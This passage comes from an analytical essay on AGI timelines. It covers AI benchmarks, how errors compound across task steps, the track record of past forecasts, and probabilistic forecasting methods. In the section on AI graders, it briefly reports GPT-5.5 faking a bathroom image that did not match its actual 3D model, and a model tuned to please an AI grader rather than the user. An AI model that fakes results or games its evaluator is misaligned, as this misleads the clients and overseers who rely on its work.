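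Even so, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is strong evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that AI improves only where a machine can check the answer. People judged these projects, many of which depend on design sense.

The index is much weaker evidence about context. Mazeika and colleagues made sure every brief and its files contained all the information needed, and left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. An agent could therefore pass every project and still work poorly with colleagues. None of the six models that Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

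The results also show how uneven AI's abilities are. On METR's tasks, models fail more often when the task takes people longer. The Center for AI Safety did not find this pattern in freelance work, where success stayed flat or rose slightly with human time. Models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. The time horizon therefore has no clear meaning for freelance work as a whole, and a forecast that AI will handle month-long programming tasks in 2028 cannot be extended to month-long tasks in general.

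### Can AI judge what it cannot check?

Running a project well depends on deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this skill in models by asking them which of two AI safety research proposals was better.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They agreed on only 53% of comparisons, hardly more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher was highly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and estimate that other researchers would agree with these judgments 77% of the time.

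Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none differed from guessing by more than chance could explain. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than Fable 5 and among the best at general agent tasks, scored close to 50%.

With only 92 comparisons, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so TASTE can't rank the models reliably. Some of the errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Hiding that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 comparisons where both proposals answered the same question. Still, TASTE shows that models can improve a great deal at coding without improving as much at this kind of judgement. The agents that did poor research when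 they worked alone had the same weakness in judgement.

Poor judgement would also limit one of the main ideas for training AI on ill-defined work, which is to have AI grade the answers. 80,000 Hours suggests this could work because recognising a good strategy is easier than devising one. The Center for AI Safety built an AI grader for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The grader then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its actual 3D model. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and current models are not good at using 3D software.

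The grader did rank the models in nearly the right order, and reinforcement learning mostly depends on identifying the best of several attempts. But training could reward whatever fools the grader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains of a similar problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at producing what an AI grader would score highly and bad at working out what the user wants.

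### How steady gains become sudden usefulness

AI can improve steadily at a type of work for years before anyone finds it useful for that work. In an example from 80,000 Hours, an agent needs tens of steps to book a hotel. If each step goes right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For a 20-step job, this gives the earlier figures of 12% at 90% reliability per step and 82% at 99%.

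Suppose that developers halve the error rate at regular intervals:

| Errors per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 12% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 36% | Almost 0% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 8% |
| 0.63% | 88% | 29% |
| 0.31% | 94% | 53% |

An employer who wants at least even odds of success on a 20-step job can't use the agent in the first three rows but can in the fourth, though the model improves at the same pace throughout. For a 200-step job, the change comes about three halvings later. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, described a similar change. In January 2026 he said that an AI's work began with insight and then "it's all garbage". In May he said that AI agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with advanced degrees weeks or months.

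The Remote Labor Index also fits the pattern. From October 2025 to mid-2026, and again from mid-2026 to November, the odds of success (successes per failure) doubled a little faster than once every three months. The best score rose by 13 percentage points in the first period, over about eight months, and by 26 points in the second, over about five.

So if AI's error rate at a job is falling, its failure today is weak evidence that it will still fail in two years. When success rates are close to zero, it is hard to tell whether the error rate is falling. An observer would see no progress in the first three rows of the 200-step column. Mazeika and colleagues addressed this problem in 2025 by having people compare two failed attempts and say which came closer to an acceptable result. Newer models generally did better in these comparisons several months before the pass rate changed much.

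### When errors are not independent

The formula pⁿ is only a rough guide, because real errors tend to come together. METR's results show this. If longer tasks simply had more steps, each equally likely to go wrong, the 80% time horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, because

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon would then be nearly four hours, but METR's figure is 70 minutes. The shape of METR's curve exaggerates the gap between the two horizons, but even with the adjustment in METR's note that narrows it most, the 50% horizon is about four times as long as the 80% horizon. Models must therefore be reliable at some tasks and hopeless at others of the same length.

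Such clustering greatly changes the success rate. Suppose an agent is 99.9% reliable per step on half of its 20-step jobs and 80% reliable on the other half. Its average reliability is still 90%, but it completes about 50% of the jobs instead of 12%. But trying again helps much less. With independent errors, three attempts at each job would raise the success rate from 12% to 32%, if someone could identify the successful attempt. With clustered errors, three attempts raise it only from 50% to 52%, because the agent keeps failing the same jobs. Further progress then depends on learning to do those jobs, since making fewer errors on the others adds very little.

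A misunderstanding at the start can also link errors. An agent that misreads what the client wants can carry out the next 19 steps perfectly and still produce something useless.

Agents can also correct their mistakes, so the formula underestimates how often they succeed. An agent that gets 10% of steps wrong but catches and fixes nine-tenths of its errors is in effect 99% reliable per step, and completes 82% of 20-step jobs. This ability helps a lot in programming, where the agent can run the code and see what breaks. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures in freelance projects to agents that could not check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development. Tasks without a quick check are therefore harder for AI both to learn and to carry out.

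### Further behind or moving more slowly

AI is worse at messy work than at tidy work, but this alone doesn't refute premise 4. It matters a great deal whether AI is only behind on messy work or is also improving at it more slowly.

Suppose an AI's time horizon for messy work is a tenth of its horizon for tidy work, and both double every four months. Messy work is then 3.3 doublings, or 13 months, behind. Even a hundredfold gap would delay it by only 27 months. Now suppose the horizon for messy work doubles once a year instead. That horizon then takes 40 months to reach the present level for tidy work, and by then the gap has grown from tenfold to a thousandfold.

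METR's evidence favours the first possibility. METR rated its tasks for messiness, which includes unclear criteria for success. According to 80,000 Hours, it found similar rates of progress on messier and cleaner tasks, and also in the other domains it has measured.

This is the best direct support for premise 4, but it covers a narrow range of messiness because even METR's messier tasks are self-contained. Rates of progress do sometimes differ. For example, WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed none of the recent acceleration.

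### What would show that the gap is closing

If scores on the Remote Labor Index keep rising at their recent pace, the best score will pass 80% around the middle of 2027. That would show that AI can do most self-contained freelance work. Good results on a better test, with clients who answer questions, change their minds and reject drafts, would be much stronger evidence for premise 4. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon should move closer to a third of the 50% horizon as the jobs that models reliably fail become rarer. On TASTE, models should approach the researchers' 77% without special training on research proposals.

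The most direct test of Patel's objection would compare two copies of the same model at the same company, one that had worked there for three months and one just deployed. If the first copy did much better on new assignments, AI would have started to learn on the job.

The gap will look lasting if scores in mathematics and coding keep rising while the Remote Labor Index levels off, or if successive models stay near 50% on TASTE. It will also look lasting if developers still have to build a separate training environment for every new skill. In that case, AI might cover more and more jobs, but only one by one, and work that nobody can simulate would come last.

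Revenue is harder to interpret. It is difficult to fake, and 80,000 Hours reports that frontier AI revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. But companies would also pay a great deal for AI that was superb at programming and mediocre at everything else. Revenue would be evidence for premise 4 if it grew as fast in work that depends on context, such as management or negotiation, as it has in coding.

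## How earlier forecasts have fared

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. Optimists have a poor record over the long run, but they have done better than sceptics in the past two years. Both results depend heavily on which forecasts can be scored so far.

### Dates that came and went

In a 1957 lecture, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell announced that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and that one would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" (*Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*). In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". The chess prediction took 40 years to come true, and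 the prediction about work still hasn't. Simon and Newell were extrapolating from only a few early programs and a sense that research was moving fast.

In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good projected an intelligent machine in 1993, give or take ten years. He based this on an estimate that the brain has about 10¹² neurons and an assumption that electronic parts would keep shrinking. Even the hardware wasn't ready in 1993, when the fastest computers performed about 10¹¹ calculations a second, a ten-thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

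In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, and projected that affordable hardware would match it in the 2020s. This forecast was about hardware rather than AGI, and it has held up well. By Carlsmith's estimate, a single H100 chip, launched in 2022, has the raw speed of one brain.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median if the prediction came from a group. He and Sotala then compared each predicted date with the year the prediction was made.

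The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions were for AI in 16 to 25 years, which is soon enough to make the work seem important but too far off for anyone to check soon. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their timeframes were similar to those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

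The record of earlier AGI forecasts is not very surprising, because experts judge best when they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. People who predict when AGI will arrive can do neither.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts did no better than amateurs, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. In Armstrong's recount, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. The clustering therefore remained, but it was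 strongest among AGI researchers, and optimists are more likely to choose that field.

Famous predictions are also a poor guide to what most researchers thought. In a 1970s survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie, most respondents expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count the whole survey as one prediction.

Any history of AGI forecasts has a more basic problem, which is that AGI has not arrived, so the only forecasts that can have failed are those whose dates were too early. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2100, for example, can't have failed yet. This would be true even if the sceptics' dates later turned out to be worse. The history is still a good reason to distrust dates that people produce by intuition, because "about twenty years away" was a popular answer for decades, whatever the state of the technology.

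### Eighteen months of surprises

Forecasts about the next year or two can overestimate or underestimate progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of results. He had made most of his in August 2025 for a panel that also surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events).

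| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
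| Annualised revenue from all frontier AI | $225 billion (Todd) | Probably lower |

Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030, and his forecasts were still higher than most. He says superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Even *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

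It is too early to judge Todd's horizon forecast. If the recent pace continues, the best models' horizon would grow from three hours in September to about five and a half by the end of December, within his range of five to nine.

The surprises of 2025 and 2026 are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, because many of the forecasts depended on the same trend. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a forecast between the fast trend and the slow one. When the fast trend continued, many forecasts turned out too low for the same reason. Five independent forecasts, each equally likely to be too high or too low, would all be too low about 3% of the time, compared with half the time if all five depended on one trend.

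Todd scored these forecasts in October, two months before most of them were due, and this timing also favours his conclusion. AI can pass a forecast that is too low at any time, but a forecast that is too high can't be shown to be wrong until the deadline. This bias is the reverse of the one in the history of AGI dates, though it cannot explain misses as large as those on FrontierMath.

The verdict depends on which forecasts are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September came true. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

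Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". People were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most forecasters had expected, but too little to transform an economy. Someone who forecast the benchmark scores correctly would still have been wrong to infer an economic upheaval from them.

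### Simple trends against expert judgement

An older tournament, held in 2022, is less open to the charge of cherry-picking. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, 38 of which have since been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI achieved this in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

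The same superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters and the median of the whole group also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This is the best evidence in the record for extrapolation, though the rule did well partly because some questions were about things that change slowly.

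Forecasters did much better in a survey that ran around the start of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030. The median forecast across all respondents for the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were too optimistic about one coding benchmark (forecast 88%, result 81%) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity one (forecast 62%, result 82%). They also expected about half the revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI went on to earn.

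The forecasters' success on FrontierMath owed much to OpenAI's announcement, while the survey was open, that its model o3 had raised the record from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the record passed the median pre-announcement forecast by the end of 2024, a year early. Forecasters responded sensibly to the jump but had not predicted it.

Neither contest gives much evidence about who is right on AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not correlate with views on long-term risks. A sceptic can forecast next year's benchmark scores perfectly and still deny that they lead to general ability, so accurate forecasts support premises 1 and 2 but barely test premise 4.

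### The mathematics forecasts

The largest miss was in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, about 250 of whom were asked when AI could solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers gave a slightly later median of about 2054.

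In September 2026, OpenAI's models solved one of the prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, and guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

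Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something whose solution nobody can forecast. They contrasted insight with "grind", steady work that people can schedule fairly well, and suggested that such an old problem would probably not be solved soon. Since then, AI has made it possible to get at least some mathematical insight by using more computation.

Other forecasters came closer, though they were answering different questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A success in 2026 doesn't make that forecast wrong. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) drew just 17 forecasters, with a median of December 2035. It requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so Alpöge's guidance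 rules out the Riemann result. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and truly new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Survey answers of this kind depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, the answer was 17 years away. When they instead named future years and asked for the probability by each, the answer was 34 years away. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. That would tend to make forecasts too early, so it is more surprising that one was 28 years too late.

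The researchers also got the order wrong. Of 39 tasks, they expected AI to solve the Millennium problem last, eight years after it could write a high-quality machine-learning paper. AI solved the problem while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were still writing papers that graders rejected. The researchers had probably ranked the tasks by how hard people find them. A better guide would have been whether a machine can check the result, and by that standard the mathematics result is weak evidence that AI will soon do work that can't be checked quickly.

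Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He is scathing about people who now wait for a further sign. Anyone who made that commitment should explain why they are still waiting, and they can reasonably say the sign was badly chosen only if they offer a better one. Simon and Newell also chose a poor sign when they put chess first on their list, since the machine that eventually won the title could only play chess.

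### Dates that keep moving

Forecasters who expect to move their date earlier next year should move it now, so a good forecast should not drift in a predictable direction. The large surveys have failed this test in recent years. Their combined date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In 2020, Cotra modeled the computation needed for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution and got a median date of 2052. Two years later, she moved it to 2040.

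The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research in 2027, its authors' most likely year. Their medians were later, and moved later still during 2025. In 2026 they moved earlier three times, in April, August and November. Between the start of the year and August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to November 2027, and Lifland's from early 2032 to January 2030. METR's study of Anthropic prompted the November change.

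Much of this looks like honest updating. The group publishes each change with its reasons, and some of those reasons were events anyone could check. By February, for example, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code was earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its release. The AI Futures Project also compared events with its scenario, *AI 2027*, and in April judged that they were moving about 65% as fast. By August its estimate was 70–90%. Three moves in the same direction in one year don't prove that the forecasters were reacting too slowly, since an unbiased forecaster would produce a run like that a quarter of the time.

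The size of the revisions is harder to excuse. Kokotajlo's median came forward by about two years in eight months, and Lifland and colleagues could not firmly explain why their model had not predicted the speed-up at Anthropic. Openness about a model's failures makes the model easier to correct but doesn't make its next date reliable. If new evidence can shift a median that much in eight months, a forecast of a particular month needs a margin of at least a few years on either side.

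## Uncertainty about dates and the probability of early arrival

If a forecast could be off by several years in either direction, AGI could come later than expected as well as sooner. Premise 5 is that early dates still have a real probability because the date is uncertain. Whether that follows depends on the forecast's central date.

Suppose a forecaster estimates a median wait for AGI and is 80% confident that the true wait is within a given factor of it. The table shows the resulting chance that AGI arrives within five years, assuming a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale).

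| Median wait | Within a factor of 1.5 | Within a factor of 5 | Within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 76% | 57% | 55% |
| 30 years | Almost 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 300 years | Almost 0% | 0.06% | 1% |

Greater uncertainty about when AGI will arrive raises the probability of early arrival if the median estimate is thirty years away, but lowers it if the median is four years away. If the median is 300 years away, the probability of early arrival is only about 1%, even if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Uncertainty therefore supports early dates only if other evidence has already brought the median down from centuries to decades or years.

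The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, that almost everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates for AGI. Well-informed people have disagreed about AGI for years, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are mistaken. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He is forecasting AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. In August, Wiblin reported that Ord's median was still 2038, though he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

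Even forecasters known for early dates spread their probability over a wide range of years. In the forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that Ord reproduces, the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but the chance of this happening by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the chance of a date after 2050 was more than 10%, so 2028 alone is a poor summary of his view.

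Ord also warns against using uncertainty to justify choosing a convenient date. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the nearby town can't plan as if it won't erupt just because experts consider that possible too. Similarly, uncertainty about when AGI will arrive doesn't justify assuming that it will arrive in 2028.

### A prior from past technologies

One way to estimate a probability is to start from how long similar projects have taken. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI can do.

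As Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains, the model treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Every failed year is a reason to think that this chance is lower. If f is the estimated chance in the first year, then after n years without success, the chance for the next year is

1 / (n + 1/f).

Setting f to one half gives Laplace's rule of succession. By the end of 2020, AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 there was a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, which is far too high for such an ambitious project.

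Davidson therefore chose f by looking at other technologies. He listed 11 major advances in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years to complete, and also considered how often a technology transforms work and society. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, though he called all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

The chance of success at some point in the next m years is

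m / (n + 1/f + m − 1).

With f at 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. The 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so they can't justify a much lower forecast. That would require believing that AGI was always likely to take many centuries.

Counting years ignores how much more work now goes into each one. If an attempt is instead a fixed percentage increase in total research effort or in compute, the years to 2036 contain far more attempts, because both are growing fast. This raises the probability from 4% to 8% when attempts are measured by research effort, and to 15% when they are measured by compute. Davidson gave a weight of 30% to each of the three versions and 10% to the possibility that AGI will never arrive. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

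A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could estimate. Davidson agrees that research is not really a series of identical attempts. But when he modelled AGI as a sequence of steps that researchers had to complete in order, the yearly chance of AGI after a few decades was within a factor of two of his original estimate.

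The method's more serious limitation is that it deliberately ignores how capable AI has become, which many people consider the most important evidence. Davidson thought in 2021 that this omission made the method's near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. After the progress of the past five years, it probably makes them too low.

### Multiplying the steps

Another method lists everything that has to happen and multiplies the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, applied it to AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than human cost. They estimated the chance of each step by 2043, assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded:

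| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
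| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. They thought even 3% was unlikely, and that getting above 10% would require unreasonably high estimates for the individual steps.

One objection is that many of the steps are correlated. Two independent steps with a 50% chance each will both happen 25% of the time, but if success at one raises the chance of the other to 90%, both will happen 45% of the time. A commenter pointed out that cheap AGI and a huge expansion of chip production would probably go together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but replied that their figures already allow for this, and that their estimate for chip production would be far below 46% if they hadn't assumed success at the earlier steps.

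The reply is mathematically correct, since multiplying conditional probabilities is valid however closely the steps are related. But it is hard to adjust each estimate far enough for a world in which several unlikely things have already happened, and small errors compound quickly over ten steps. Ten steps at 58% each give a joint probability of 0.4%, while ten at 80% give 11%.

The last five steps show the problem. Their probabilities are conditional on cheap AGI and huge numbers of robots and chips already existing, so a war or a depression can't have prevented them. The chance that such events still derail progress before 2043 should therefore be small, but these steps together reduce the result by 62%.

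A step may also be easier or less necessary than it looks. Another commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected that the paper gives very little probability to AI learning in parallel, although developers already train models this way. A model that learns less from each example than a person does can still learn faster overall if thousands of copies practise at once.

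Much of the pessimism comes from the definition of AGI. If AGI only has to do cognitive tasks, at any price, the steps about running costs, robots and mass production of chips are unnecessary, and the remaining probabilities multiply to 9%. Also removing the requirement that AGI learn faster than people raises the result to 23%. These figures are rough, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders might have given different estimates for a shorter list of steps.

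### What has happened to costs

The lowest estimate in the list is the 16% chance that AGI will cost less than $25 an hour to run. Nobody can test this directly before AGI exists, but the hardware is already cheap enough on a middling estimate of the computing power AGI needs. At the New Carlisle site, the equivalent of one H100 chip cost about $50,000, or $1.14 an hour over five years of continuous use. Electricity adds perhaps 20 cents an hour. So $25 an hour would pay for more than 15 such chips. Their combined speed would be over ten times what Carlsmith thought would probably match a human brain, though below the top of his main range.

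80,000 Hours points out that better algorithms usually make models cheaper to run as well as to train. If running costs fell tenfold every two years, an AGI that cost $2,500 an hour in 2030 would cost $25 an hour by 2034.

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of present prices. In mid-2026, the budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. An attempt at a typical project therefore cost at most about $4 for each hour of human work, or $13 for Fable 5. But fewer than one in six of Fable 5's attempts passed, and these failures could raise its cost per accepted project from $13 to about $80 per human hour.

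Costs could still rise if AGI needs to think for a very long time about each task, as the models that solved a Millennium problem did. Even so, the estimate of 16% by 2043 now looks much too low. Raising it to 80% would increase the final probability only from 0.4% to 2%, so a much higher result would require raising several of the other estimates too.

### Averaging over models

A third method is to average the results of different models of AI progress, since nobody knows which model is right. The forecaster weights each model by the probability that it is roughly correct.

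Here is an invented case. In one model, current trends continue and AI speeds up its own development, which gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2030. In another, shortages slow progress first, and the chance is 15%. In a third, present methods don't lead to general ability, and the chance is 5%. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the combined probability is

0.4 × 70% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.3 × 5% = 34%.

The fast model contributes 28 of the 34 percentage points, so its weight matters far more than the exact chances in the slower models. If its weight fell to 0.2 and the other two rose to 0.4 each, the total would fall to 22%. The present trend is unusual, which is one reason to give the slower models substantial weight. Shah and colleagues note that training compute has grown faster than mobile phones (twofold a year) or genome sequencing (3.3-fold) did at their peak.

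Weights should change as evidence comes in. Suppose the past year's results were twice as likely under the fast model as under either of the others. Its weight would then rise from 40% to 57%, and the combined probability from 34% to 44%.

Averaging also makes very low forecasts hard to defend. Someone who gives the fast model even a 5% chance of being right must put the probability of AGI by 2030 at 3.5% or more, whatever the other models give. To get below 1%, they have to be almost 99% sure that the fast model is wrong.

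The weights remain a matter of judgement, and the right model may not be on the list. To include more views, Ord suggests simply averaging the distributions of forecasters who disagree. His example combines the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI whose dates are much later than Kokotajlo's.

### Forecasts side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May. Under the panel's strict definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much as human labour. The question also required more than half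 of the panel to agree that such a system exists.

| Forecaster | Date | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Todd, 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | 40% in the next few years, 30% later but before 2036, 30% for everything else, without a major pause |
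| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI by LEAP's definition | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI by LEAP's definition | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Ord, Forethought | March 2026 | AI able to take over the world and double the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Metaculus users, cited by Sarma and colleagues | 2025 | AI that passes a set of tests, some including robotics | About five years away |
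| AI researchers, surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |

LEAP's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Under the same condition, the experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% chance they give to AGI before 2100 yields roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Their overall probability therefore passes 50% in the later 2050s.

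The researcher survey was the latest large one when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, but it predated the first reasoning models. Forecasts on Metaculus changed much faster. Within five years, its users' estimate of the time left before AGI fell from about 50 years to about five.

### How much the definitions explain

Different definitions of AGI explain part of the spread. LEAP's definition requires AI to succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay AGI by years. The experts' other answers suggest that they expect AI to transform society before it meets this definition. They gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would at least match that of agriculture by 2040, but only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

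The AI Futures Project's dates are much earlier than LEAP's, and the difference in definitions doesn't explain why. The AI Futures Project requires AI to beat the top experts, while LEAP requires it to beat only the 90th percentile of professionals, so on skill alone the AI Futures Project should have the later date. LEAP's conditions about every occupation, cost and agreement among the panel would make its date later, but they seem unlikely to account for a gap of several decades.

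Some of that gap comes from timing, since the LEAP experts answered before METR's study of Anthropic and before AI solved its first Millennium problem. They also expected slower progress than the recent trend implies. Their median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and 8 hours by 2030. That is more than one doubling in about eight months, then slightly more than one in the next three years or longer. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, or answered the two questions separately. At the recent pace, the horizon would reach eight hours around March 2027.

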